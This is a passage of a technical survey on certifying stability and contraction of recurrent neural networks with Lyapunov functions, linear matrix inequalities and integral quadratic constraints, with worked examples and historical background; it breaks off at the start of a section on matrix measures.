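# Contraction, Lyapunov and integral quadratic constraint certificates for recurrent neural networks

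## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and what a certificate proves

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks to model industrial plants and to help control robots, tasks in which the sequence may have no natural end. In the notation of control theory the network is a discrete-time dynamical system,

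$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t, u_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $u_t$ the input and $y_t$ the output. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, put the common architectures into this form, among them echo state networks, long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs). The cells differ in $f$ and $g$ and in what the state contains.

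A recurrent network's state feeds back into itself, so a small disturbance at one step may die out or grow. A certificate is a finite object, in the simplest case a single number and more often a matrix or two, that satisfies a few inequalities. Checking these inequalities proves a property of the state for all future times, for instance that it stays bounded or that its starting value eventually stops affecting it. Control theorists have worked on such proofs since the 1940s.

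### Why testing a fixed number of steps is not enough

Applying the update $T$ times turns a recurrent network into a feedforward network with $T$ layers. Solver-based verifiers, which search exhaustively for an input that violates a stated property, can check this unrolled network, but the result covers only those $T$ steps. For example, take a single neuron with the update $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.01\,h_t)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. If it starts at 0.001, its state is only about 0.0027 after 100 steps but about 21 after 1,000.

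In general, a sufficient $T$ cannot be computed from the size of the network alone. It can for linear maps, because if some number of steps sends every state in $n$ dimensions to zero, then $n$ steps are enough. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (2001), studied $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(A h_t)$, where $A$ has rational entries and sat clips each entry to the interval from −1 to 1. This is a standard model of a neural network without input. They proved that for any computable function $f$, such as $f(n) = 2^n$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which some network with $n$ neurons eventually sends every state to zero, but not within $f(n)$ steps.

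Their main theorem is even stronger, showing that no algorithm can correctly decide, for arbitrary $A$, whether all trajectories converge to the origin. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends the result to a widely used kind of optimising controller, and credits Korda with observing that it also holds for linear plants under small ReLU controllers.

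When the saturated network is stable, a procedure from Blondel and colleagues will confirm it. The procedure checks that $A$ is stable, then follows the whole cube of possible states forward until its image lies strictly inside the cube. After that nothing saturates, and the linear dynamics take the state to zero. When the network is unstable, the procedure may run forever, and there is no general way to know how long to wait before giving up. Any test that always halts and never certifies an unstable network must therefore fail to certify some stable ones. All the certificates that follow are tests of this sort. They give sufficient conditions for stability, so a network that fails one may still be stable.

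### The working vocabulary

A *Lyapunov function* is a nonnegative function $V$ of the state that decreases along trajectories. For $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t$ the function $V(h) = h^2$ will do, since each step quarters it. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, show in two lines how such a function disposes of the horizon. Suppose that for some $\epsilon > 0$

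$$V(h) - V(f(h)) \ge \epsilon |h|^2 \quad \text{for every } h.$$

When we sum this inequality along a trajectory, the left side telescopes. Since $V$ is never negative, $\epsilon \sum_t |h_t|^2 \le V(h_0)$ for any number of terms. The infinite sum therefore converges, so $h_t$ tends to zero.

Most Lyapunov functions in this field are quadratic, $V(h) = h^\top P h$, where $P$ is *positive definite*, meaning that it is symmetric and $h^\top P h > 0$ whenever $h \neq 0$. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100 is positive definite because $h_1^2 + 100\,h_2^2$ is positive everywhere except at the origin. An *invariant set* is a set of hidden states that no admissible input can make the network leave. For example, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant for a neuron whose output is a tanh.

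*Contraction* concerns pairs of trajectories. A network is contracting if any two hidden-state trajectories under the same input sequence satisfy

$$|h^a_t - h^b_t| \le K \rho^t\, |h^a_0 - h^b_0|$$

for some constant $K$ and some contraction factor $\rho < 1$. The update $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + u_t$ has $K = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The constant $K$ is there because the ordinary distance may grow before it shrinks. Take a linear network whose matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0). Two trajectories that differ by (0, 1) differ by (2, 0) one step later, so their distance runs 1, 2, 1, 0.5. Measure a difference $d$ by $\sqrt{d_1^2 + 100\,d_2^2}$ instead, and the same distances are 10, 2, 1, 0.5. In this weighted norm every possible difference shrinks to at most 0.54 of its length at each step, and $K$ is no longer needed. Much of the work in certifying a network consists in finding weights like these.

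Convex optimisation can carry out that search. A *linear matrix inequality* (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix that depends affinely on some unknowns to be positive or negative definite. For the linear network $h_{t+1} = A h_t$, the requirement that $A^\top P A - P$ be negative definite is an LMI in the unknown $P$, and it has a positive definite solution exactly when the network is stable. A *semidefinite program* (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs, usually relaxed to allow zero eigenvalues. For example, finding the smallest $p$ for which the matrix with rows ($p$, 1) and (1, 1) has no negative eigenvalue is an SDP, and its solution is $p = 1$.

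*Incremental gain* measures how far a change of input can move the output. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control with recurrent models, uses the standard definition. The gain is at most $\gamma$ if, for every initial state, every pair of input sequences and every horizon $T$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} |y_t - y'_t|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} |u_t - u'_t|^2 .$$

The memoryless map $y_t = 3u_t$ has gain 3. Contraction alone does not bound the gain, as *BoBDeLaN* points out. With the state as output, the system $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + 1000\,u_t$ contracts by a factor of 0.5 per step and has gain 2000. If $u_t^3$ replaces $1000\,u_t$, the system still contracts at the same rate but has no finite gain.

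### Three claims that go by the name of stability

Authors call a recurrent network stable when they have proved any one of three properties. The first is that, without input, the state converges to the same equilibrium from every initial state. The second is that bounded inputs produce bounded states, which input-to-state stability refines. The third is contraction. The first and third coincide for linear networks, as Manchester and colleagues note, and people used to linear systems tend to confuse them. Four one-neuron networks are enough to distinguish the three properties.

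| $h_{t+1}$ | One equilibrium when $u = 0$ | Bounded under bounded input | Any two trajectories converge under the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(0.5h_t + u_t)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $\tanh(2h_t + u_t)$ | no | yes | no |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_t + u_t)$ | yes | yes | no |
| $h_t - 0.5\tanh(h_t) + u_t$ | yes | no | no |

In the second network, the tanh keeps every state between −1 and 1, but without input, a state that starts at 0.01 settles near 0.96, while one that starts at −0.01 settles near −0.96. With more neurons, a network can even be chaotic. Manchester and colleagues observe this for sigmoid networks, where nearby trajectories can separate rapidly while staying within a bounded interval.

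With no input, the third network's state is exactly zero after at most two steps from any starting point, and under bounded input it stays bounded. But when the input is held at 1, a copy started at 0 runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and a copy started at 1 runs 1, 0, 1, 0, so the two stay a distance of 1 apart forever. Testing the network without input would not reveal this problem. The fourth network also comes to rest without input, but a constant input of 1 increases its state by at least 0.5 per step without limit.

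Contraction is the strictest of the three properties, but it implies the other two only with a small extra condition. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) gives the example $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t - t/2 - 1$. The distance between any two trajectories halves at each step, but the trajectory that starts from zero goes to −1, −2, −3 and so on, because the driving term itself grows without limit. Tran and colleagues prove that if the update contracts in a fixed quadratic norm and $f(0, u_t)$ stays bounded, all trajectories converge exponentially to a single bounded one, which is an equilibrium when the input is constant. The definition of contraction also requires an exponential rate. Another of their examples, $h_{t+1} = h_t/\sqrt{1 + h_t^2}$, converges to zero from every starting point but is not contracting because it converges too slowly.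 Starting from 1, it is still at 0.0995 after a hundred steps.

The third claim matters in practice to people who fit recurrent models to data. The hidden state of a trained network is unobserved and generally has no physical meaning, as Bonassi and colleagues stress, so whoever runs the model has to guess $h_0$. Under contraction, the effect of a bad guess fades over time. Standard cells do not guarantee this by default. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that two copies of an ordinary GRU, started from different hidden states, may fail to converge under the same input.

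### One neuron worked in full

The first network in the table shows what a complete certificate looks like. Its update is

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5\,h_t + u_t),$$

and the only fact about tanh that the proof uses is that its slope lies between 0 and 1, so that $|\tanh a - \tanh b| \le |a - b|$. Run two copies, and write $d_t$ for the distance between their states and $e_t$ for the distance between their inputs at time $t$. Then

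$$d_{t+1} \le 0.5\,d_t + e_t .$$

When both copies receive the same input, $e_t = 0$ and the distance between them at least halves at each step. Copies that start 2 apart are less than two millionths apart after twenty steps. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general criterion that a discrete-time system contracts with factor $\rho < 1$ if, after one step, the distance between any two states is at most $\rho$ times what it was before.

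Suppose next that the copies start together and receive different inputs. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives $d_t \le e_{t-1} + 0.5\,e_{t-2} + 0.25\,e_{t-3} + \dots$, so inputs that never differ by more than $e$ keep the states within $e/(1 - 0.5) = 2e$ of each other. The same number bounds the incremental gain from $u$ to $h$, which compares sums of squares. The proof uses the function $2d^2$ and one inequality:

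$$2d_{t+1}^2 - 2d_t^2 \;\le\; 4e_t^2 - d_t^2 .$$

To verify it, put the upper bound $0.5\,d_t + e_t$ in place of $d_{t+1}$ and collect terms. The right side then exceeds the left by $\tfrac12 (d_t - 2e_t)^2$, which is a square and cannot be negative. Now add the inequality over $t = 0, \dots, T$. The terms on the left cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t^2 \;\le\; 4\sum_{t=0}^{T} e_t^2 + 2d_0^2 .$$

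When the initial states are equal, $d_0 = 0$ and the gain is at most $\sqrt 4 = 2$. Different initial states add a single term, $2d_0^2$, to the inequality, however long the network runs.

The certificate consists of two numbers, the weight 2 on the squared distance and the gain 2. Nothing in the inequality depends on $t$ or $T$. One line of algebra shows that it holds for every pair of nonnegative numbers $d_t$ and $e_t$, and the summation extends it to any finite number of steps.

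No smaller bound holds for this network. A constant input of 0.001 moves the resting state from 0 to about 0.002, and over a long run the ratio of energies can come arbitrarily close to the bound. Larger inputs have proportionally less effect because tanh flattens. A constant input of 1 moves the resting state only to about 0.9. The gain must hold for the most sensitive pair of inputs, so it can badly overstate the response for a typical pair.

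### From Lurie's problem to neural networks

In 1944 A. I. Lurie and V. N. Postnikov studied a linear control system with one nonlinear component $\varphi$ in its feedback loop, assuming only that the graph of $\varphi$ lies in a sector, $0 \le \varphi(\sigma)\sigma \le k\sigma^2$. They asked when the origin is globally stable for every such $\varphi$. This is the absolute stability problem, and *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)* (Liberzon, 2002) counts about 1500 publications on it. A recurrent network has a similar structure, with linear weights feeding nonlinear activations, and the stability proof uses little more about the activations than their slope.

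Replacing each activation by a fixed gain and checking the resulting linear systems does not prove that a network is stable. M. A. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that testing the linear functions in the sector would be enough, but V. A. Pliss refuted this in 1956 with a third-order system. Rudolf Kalman proposed in 1957 that the test would be enough if the slope of $\varphi$ were also bounded. R. E. Fitts published fourth-order counterexamples in 1966. N. E. Barabanov later found mistakes in them, constructed others, and proved Kalman's conjecture for systems up to order three.

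Lyapunov functions and V.-M. Popov's frequency criterion of 1959–1961 did work, and results of V. A. Yakubovich (1962) and Kalman (1963) connected the two methods. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) lists integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) among the later developments that grew out of the problem. An IQC is a quadratic inequality, summed or integrated over time, that a component's input and output always satisfy. In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Megretski and Rantzer (1997) based a general method on IQCs, in which the component that is hard to analyze is described by as many valid constraints as possible and an SDP is then used to search for a combination that proves stability. The report version, by Megretski and Rantzer (1995), shows how much the choice of constraints matters. For one feedback loop with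 saturation, the classical circle criterion proves stability for gains up to 8.12, Popov's criterion for gains up to 8.90, and a richer family of constraints due to Zames and Falb for every positive gain.

The main reference on contraction analysis in control engineering is a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine. They showed that if infinitesimal displacements between neighbouring trajectories shrink everywhere, in a suitable and possibly state-dependent metric, the trajectories converge to one another. Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis* (2005), found most of the results in a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis. Later mathematicians unknowingly rediscovered some of them. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* (2025), trace the idea back further, to Banach's fixed-point theorem.

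Manchester and colleagues combine the two lines of work for neural networks, using quadratic constraints on the activations to derive an LMI whose solutions are contracting recurrent networks. *BoBDeLaN* uses the recurrent equilibrium network, which grew out of that work and keeps a prescribed incremental gain throughout training. However, some architectures are better covered than others. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) derives sharp certificates for two classical families, firing-rate and Hopfield networks, and leaves the extension of its framework to LSTMs and transformers as future work.

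## From slope bounds on activations to a contraction certificate

The proof for one neuron extends to a network of any size. In a network, however, a difference in one neuron can move to another at the next step, so the norm has to weight the neurons relative to each other.

### Separating the weights from the activations

The derivation starts by putting everything linear in one block and all the activations in another. Control theorists call this the Lurie form:

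$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B w_t + b_t, \qquad v_t = C h_t + c_t, \qquad w_t = \phi(v_t).$$

Here $\phi$ acts on each entry of $v_t$ separately, and $b_t$ and $c_t$ are the input terms. A firing-rate network, $h_{t+1} = \phi(W h_t + u_t)$, has $A = 0$, $B = I$ and $C = W$. A Hopfield network, $h_{t+1} = W\phi(h_t) + u_t$, applies the activation before the weights, so $A = 0$, $B = W$ and $C = I$.

The form also covers networks with several layers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) stacks the activations of all layers into one vector. The matrix that multiplies this vector has the layers' weights just below its diagonal, so each layer feeds only the next.

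When two copies of the network run on the same input, $b_t$ and $c_t$ cancel in the difference between the copies, which we write as $\Delta$. In a firing-rate network, this leaves $\Delta v = W \Delta h$, and the copies' next states differ by $\Delta w$.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

If the slope of $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, then $\Delta w_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$ for every neuron $i$. So $\Delta w_i$ and $\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i$ never have opposite signs, and

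$$\Delta w_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0 .$$

This is an *incremental quadratic constraint*, "incremental" because it concerns differences between two trajectories. It is all that the proof will know about the activation. Multiplying each neuron's constraint by a positive number $2q_i$ and adding them up gives

$$2\,\Delta w^\top Q\,(W\Delta h - \Delta w) \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $Q$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $q_i$.

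The aim is to show that the network contracts by a factor $\rho$ in the norm weighted by $P$, which means that $\Delta w^\top P \Delta w \le \rho^2 \Delta h^\top P \Delta h$. This only has to hold for pairs $(\Delta h, \Delta w)$ that the network can produce, but that set is awkward to describe. The *S-procedure* gets around the problem by adding the constraint to the desired inequality and demanding that

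$$\Delta w^\top P \Delta w - \rho^2 \Delta h^\top P \Delta h + 2\,\Delta w^\top Q\,(W\Delta h - \Delta w) \le 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta h$ and $\Delta w$ whatsoever. For pairs that the network can produce, the last term is nonnegative, so the rest must be at most zero, which is the contraction inequality. According to Derinkuyu and Pınar, Lurie and Postnikov used this device in 1944 without justifying it theoretically, and Yakubovich and his students supplied the theory in 1971.

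The left side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector $(\Delta h, \Delta w)$, so the demand is equivalent to

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho^2 P & (QW)^\top \\ QW & P - 2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad P \succ 0,\quad Q \succ 0 \text{ diagonal},$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Gokhale, Proskurnikov, Kawano and Bullo give this condition in *Contracting Neural Networks*. Once $W$ and $\rho$ are fixed, it is an LMI in $P$ and $Q$, and a semidefinite solver can search for both at once. Repeating the search with smaller and smaller $\rho$ finds the best factor that the test can certify.

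For a single neuron with weight 0.5 and $P = 1$, the LMI reduces to $\rho^2 \ge 0.25\,q^2/(2q - 1)$ with $q > 0.5$. The best choice, $q = 1$, gives the same factor of 0.5 as the direct proof, while $q = 0.6$ gives a weaker bound of 0.67. Manchester and colleagues warn that conditions of this kind are generally very conservative when the multiplier is fixed in advance, so the solver has to choose $Q$ together with $P$.

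### A certificate for two neurons

Take the firing-rate network $h_{t+1} = \phi(W h_t + u_t)$ with

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

and any activation with slope between 0 and 1. The simplest test asks whether the spectral norm of $W$, the most by which it can stretch a vector, is below 1. It is 1.3, because $W$ sends $(1, 1)$ to $(1.3, -1.3)$, so the test fails.

However, $W$ sends $(1, -1)$ to $(-0.3, -0.3)$. The direction in which differences grow leads straight into the one in which they shrink. A norm can exploit this by counting a difference along $(1,1)$ as longer to begin with. One that does so is

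$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = 0.8\,I, \qquad \rho^2 = 0.78 .$$

Under this $P$, the squared length of $(1,1)$ is 2.8 and that of $(1,-1)$ is 1.2. The LMI involves a four-by-four matrix, but $W$ swaps the two directions, and both are eigenvectors of $P$. In coordinates along them the matrix splits into two blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1.092 & 1.04 \\ 1.04 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -0.468 & -0.24 \\ -0.24 & -0.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

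Both blocks have negative diagonal entries and positive determinants, 0.0104 and 0.036, so they are negative definite and the network contracts by a factor of $\sqrt{0.78} \approx 0.883$ per step. In the ordinary norm, the distance between two trajectories after $t$ steps is at most $1.53 \times 0.883^t$ times the initial distance. The factor $1.53 \approx \sqrt{1.4/0.6}$ comes from changing norms.

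A better choice of norm improves the contraction factor. If the off-diagonal entries of $P$ are 0.625 and $Q = I$, the LMI holds with $\rho = 0.8$, and both determinants are then zero.

No norm can certify a contraction rate below 0.8 if the activation is a ReLU. Suppose two copies of the network start a small distance $d$ apart in neuron 1 only, and the inputs switch neuron 1 off and leave neuron 2 on. After one step the difference is $(0, -0.8d)$. If the inputs then switch neuron 2 off and neuron 1 on, the difference becomes $(-0.64d, 0)$. Repeating this pattern multiplies the difference by −0.64 every two steps, so it shrinks by an average factor of 0.8 per step in every norm. The LMI therefore finds the exact worst-case rate for this network.

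### When the activation may also decrease

Many older tests assume only that activations are non-expansive, meaning that the slope lies between −1 and 1. The constraint for each neuron is then $\Delta w_i^2 \le \Delta v_i^2$, and the same derivation gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho^2 P + W^\top Q W & 0 \\ 0 & P - Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The two diagonal blocks give $W^\top Q W \preceq \rho^2 P$ and $P \preceq Q$, which together imply $W^\top Q W \preceq \rho^2 Q$. Conversely, if a diagonal $Q$ satisfies this inequality, $P = Q$ satisfies the LMI, so allowing a non-diagonal $P$, whose norm mixes neurons, does not certify any more networks. The test therefore reduces to *Schur diagonal stability*, the existence of a positive diagonal $Q$ for which $W^\top Q W - Q$ is negative definite.

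In *RNNs of RNNs*, Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) trace the $Q = I$ case of this condition to Jaeger's 2001 work on echo state networks, and the version with general diagonal weights to Buehner and Young in 2006. Miller and Hardt rediscovered the $Q = I$ case in machine learning in 2018.

The two-neuron network fails this test because activations with slope −1 are now allowed. If neuron 1 uses $\phi(x) = x$ and neuron 2 uses $\phi(x) = -x$, the update matrix has rows (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.3. A difference along $(1,1)$ then grows by 30% at every step. The network is unstable for some activations in the larger class, so no valid test for that class could accept it. ReLU and tanh never decrease, but this test does not use that fact, so it rejects the network even with those activations.

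Any $W$ that passes the $[-1,1]$ test also passes the $[0,1]$ test. With the same $P$ and $Q$, the quadratic form for $[0,1]$ equals the one for $[-1,1]$ minus the nonnegative term $(W\Delta h - \Delta w)^\top Q (W\Delta h - \Delta w)$. The two-neuron example shows that the converse is false.

A different relaxation of diagonal stability comes from D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a class of recurrent neural networks*. Recurrent models used in control often have some state entries with no activation at all, for instance entries that merely store past inputs and outputs. An entry without an activation has no uncertain slope, so there is no reason to restrict its weights in the norm. Their condition for $h_{t+1} = f(A h_t + B u_t)$ is that

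$$\tilde A^\top P \tilde A - P \prec 0,$$

where $\tilde A$ is $A$ with each row multiplied by the largest absolute slope of its activation. Only the rows and columns of $P$ that belong to nonlinear neurons must be zero off the diagonal. The conclusion is incremental input-to-state stability: the distance between two states is at most a decaying function of the initial distance plus a function of the largest difference between the inputs.

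D'Amico and colleagues prove that their test accepts every network that any of four earlier tests accepts, after simplifying some of the earlier model classes to match theirs. One of their examples has

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.0264 & -2.1459 \\ 0.1210 & -0.2080 \end{bmatrix},$$

with a spectral norm above 2. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 strongly, but neuron 1 hardly drives neuron 2, and a diagonal $P$ with entries 0.2919 and 1.8481 is enough to prove stability. A solver found no solution to an earlier contraction condition for the same matrix. When every neuron is nonlinear and has maximum slope 1, though, the condition is just Schur diagonal stability, so it also rejects the two-neuron network. It gains from linear states, whereas the $[0,1]$ LMI gains from activations that never decrease.

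The two gains can be combined. The general Lurie form allows $A \ne 0$, and the LMI that Manchester and colleagues derive for it covers all stable linear systems as well as contracting networks whose activations have slopes in $[0,1]$. They note that some earlier families of contracting recurrent networks did not include every stable linear system.

### Continuous time and Hopfield networks

The continuous-time firing-rate network is $\dot h = -h + \phi(Wh + u)$, in which the term $-h$ makes the state leak away. Here contraction at rate $c$ means that distances shrink like $e^{-ct}$. For slopes in $[0,1]$ the condition in *Contracting Neural Networks* becomes

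$$\begin{bmatrix} -2(1-c)P & (P + QW)^\top \\ P + QW & -2Q \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Any $W$ that passes the discrete-time test with factor $\rho$ also passes the continuous-time test with $c = (1-\rho^2)/2$ and the same $P$ and $Q$. This follows from adding the negative semidefinite matrix with blocks $-P, P, P, -P$ to the discrete-time LMI. The two-neuron network has $\rho^2 = 0.64$, so its continuous-time version contracts at a rate of at least 0.18.

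The converse is false. A single neuron with weight −3 contracts in continuous time, because the feedback pushes the state back faster, but in discrete time it overshoots, and with $\phi(x) = x$ its state triples in size at each step. Of the four combinations of time and slope range, continuous time with slopes in $[0,1]$ allows the most weight matrices, and discrete time with slopes in $[-1,1]$ allows the fewest. The same paper also gives an exact formula for all the matrices in the largest set, which is useful for training networks that contract by construction.

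Results for firing-rate networks carry over to Hopfield networks with transposed weights, because $W$ passes a firing-rate test exactly when $W^\top$ passes the corresponding Hopfield test. In continuous time, the new certificate consists of $P^{-1}$ and $Q^{-1}$. In discrete time with slopes in $[0,1]$, it consists of $\rho^{-2}P^{-1}$ and $Q^{-1}$.

The two models are also related more directly in discrete time. If $h_{t+1} = \phi(Wh_t + u_t)$, the activation's input $v_t = Wh_t + u_t$ satisfies $v_{t+1} = W\phi(v_t) + u_{t+1}$, which is a Hopfield network with the same $W$. When $W$ is invertible, replacing $P$ by $W^{-\top} P W^{-1}$ turns one LMI for slopes in $[0,1]$ into the other. Together with the duality, this means that an invertible $W$ passes exactly when $W^\top$ does.

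### How sharp the conditions are

The two 2026 papers call their conditions sharp. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* explains that this means the conditions are the tightest that the S-procedure can deliver from these incremental multipliers, so a contracting network may still fail them.

For symmetric weights in continuous time, the LMI gives the exact contraction rate. Let $\alpha$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W$. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) showed that the network contracts at rate $1 - \alpha$ when $0 < \alpha < 1$, and the LMI recovers this rate. No faster rate can be guaranteed, because with $\phi(x) = x$ the network is linear and converges at exactly that rate. If all eigenvalues are negative, $P = -W$ and $Q = I$ give rate 1, the rate of the leak alone.

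For other weights, the S-procedure can be conservative. It is exact for a single quadratic constraint, provided that some point satisfies the constraint strictly. *ORF 523 Lecture 12* (Hall, 2017) presents this result, the S-lemma, as a special case of a method that in general gives only a relaxation. A network with $n$ neurons has $n$ constraints, one for each activation, so the S-lemma does not apply when $n > 1$.

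We can measure the loss in the two-neuron example. The next difference is $DW\Delta h$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. For a given $P$, the worst case always occurs when every slope is 0 or 1, so with two neurons, checking four matrices gives the exact contraction factor. For the $P$ with off-diagonal entries 0.4, this factor is 0.851, while the LMI with the best possible $Q$ certifies 0.870. The loss disappears in this example when the solver also chooses $P$, but this is not guaranteed in general.

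The exact test needs $2^n$ inequalities, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons. For the same network, the LMI involves one $100 \times 100$ matrix with 1,325 unknowns. Most users will accept a more conservative test in exchange for the smaller computation. Richer multipliers, including dynamic ones that link different time steps, can remove some of the conservatism.

A single fixed $P$ is a separate restriction, and even the exact test for a given $P$ does not remove it. The standard example is the continuous-time network with

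$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With $\phi(x) = x$ it spirals into its equilibrium, and $W - I$ satisfies *Lyapunov diagonal stability*, which means that some positive diagonal $Q$ makes $Q(W-I) + (W-I)^\top Q$ negative definite. The LMI requires this property, but *Contracting Neural Networks* uses this matrix to show that the property is not sufficient. If neuron 1 has slope 1 and neuron 2 has slope 0, differences can shrink in the norm weighted by $P$ only if $p_{22} > 4p_{11}$. Swapping the slopes changes the condition to $p_{11} > 4p_{22}$, and no positive definite $P$ satisfies both.

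The paper states that contraction fails in every fixed norm, though its proof covers only weighted Euclidean norms. For ReLU, the broader statement is also true. If the input keeps neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off for one unit of time, then swaps them for another unit, a small difference of $(0, 1)$ becomes about $(0.54, -2.03)$, up to a common scale factor. Small differences grow by a factor of about 1.9 with each repeat of this cycle, so the network does not contract at all and the LMI correctly rules it out.

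The example comes from Kozachkov and colleagues, who used entries of 2 and −2 and proved that no constant weighted Euclidean norm works for entries of magnitude 2 or more. They left open whether diagonal stability still implies contraction in some more general sense. The switching inputs above show that it does not for ReLU networks.

With entries of 2 and −2, however, the verdict is different. For entries $c$ and $-c$, the most damaging pattern of slopes multiplies a difference by

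$$\sqrt{1 + c^2}\; e^{-1 - \arctan(1/c)/c}$$

in the time it takes to turn by a right angle. This is 0.65 for $c = 2$ and reaches 1 only near $c = 2.88$. Between 2 and 2.88 the network contracts under every input, but no single $P$ can prove it.

Several quadratic functions together can certify contraction in cases where a single one cannot. In discrete time, the relevant quantity is the *joint spectral radius*, the fastest rate per step at which products of matrices from a given set can grow. For the two-neuron network, the set contains the four matrices $DW$, and the radius is 0.8. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) proves that the maximum of enough quadratic functions can approximate the joint spectral radius as closely as desired. For $m$ matrices and any positive integer $l$, *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph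 Lyapunov Functions* (2011) gives an explicit construction with $m^{l-1}$ quadratic functions and $m^l$ inequalities. Accuracy improves with $l$, but a network of ten neurons has $m = 1024$ slope patterns, so even $l = 2$ requires more than a million inequalities.

The slope range also makes the certificate conservative, because the certificate must hold for every combination of slopes, including all zeros, even if the network never visits states with those slopes. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, show this effect in a related test for convergence to the origin. Their LMI can hold only if a single quadratic Lyapunov function proves the system stable both with every slope at 1 and with every slope at 0. A control loop with an integrator, which sums past errors, fails at slope 0 because the integrator's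 state does not decay on its own. La Bella and colleagues consider the global condition often too conservative for practical use and replace it with guarantees for a limited region of states.

### Connecting certified networks

Engineers often build a large system out of smaller networks and would like to certify the parts only once. This works for a chain, because D'Amico and colleagues prove that if each system in a series passes their test, so does the whole series.

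Feedback is harder because it can destabilize neurons that are each stable on their own. For example, two neurons with no weight on themselves form an unstable pair in the linear case if each drives the other with weight 2. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* proves a condition in the opposite direction, from the network to its parts. If a network of firing-rate subsystems passes the $[0,1]$ test, then each subsystem must pass it too, once any direct feedback from its own output to its own input is included. This holds because the LMI for a subsystem is a principal submatrix of the LMI for the whole network, and principal submatrices of a negative semidefinite matrix are negative semidefinite. So if the subsystems have no such feedback and one of them fails the test alone, the network fails it too.

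The paper has a positive result for identical subsystems on a graph, an arrangement found in graph neural networks. The columns of a matrix $X$ hold the states of the nodes, and

$$\dot X = -X + \phi(WXA + BU),$$

where $A$ describes the connections and $U$ the inputs. If $A$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and $W$ passes the continuous-time test with $P$, $Q$ and $c$, then the whole graph contracts at the same rate $c$, provided that also $PQ^{-1}P \preceq 4(1-c)P$. The proof changes to coordinates in which $A$ is diagonal. The large LMI then splits into one small LMI per eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$, with $\lambda W$ in place of $W$. Each is linear in $\lambda$, so it is enough to check $\lambda = 0$, which gives the extra condition, and $\lambda = 1$, which gives the original test.

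The size of the certificate therefore does not depend on the number of nodes. For the two-neuron network with $\rho = 0.8$, the largest eigenvalue of $P$ is 1.625 and $4(1-c) = 3.28$, so the extra condition holds. The same two small matrices certify that a graph of a million such pairs contracts at a rate of at least 0.18. For an undirected graph, normalising the adjacency matrix and averaging it with the identity can meet the eigenvalue requirement. The theorem extends to graphs that a diagonal rescaling makes symmetric, but the problem is open for general directed graphs.

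## Certificates in other norms: matrix measures and linear programs

The LMI measures the distance between two hidden states with a quadratic form, whose number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons. The test takes less computation if distance is instead the largest difference in any neuron (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or the sum of the absolute differences (the $\ell_1$ norm), with a positive weight for each neuron. Finding the best weights is then a linear program, and often just an eigenvalue computation, but the test can be much more conservative.

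### The matrix measure

Over a short time $a$, the linear system $\dot h = Ah$ moves the state from $h$ to about $(I + aA)h$. Whether distances shrink depends on how the norm of $I + aA$ changes as $a$ leaves zero. The *matrix measure*, also called the logarithmic norm, is this one-sided derivative:

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{a \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + aA\| - 1}{a}.$$

Unlike a norm, it can be negative. The $1 \times 1$ matrix $-3$ has norm 3 and measure $-3$. For the three common norms,

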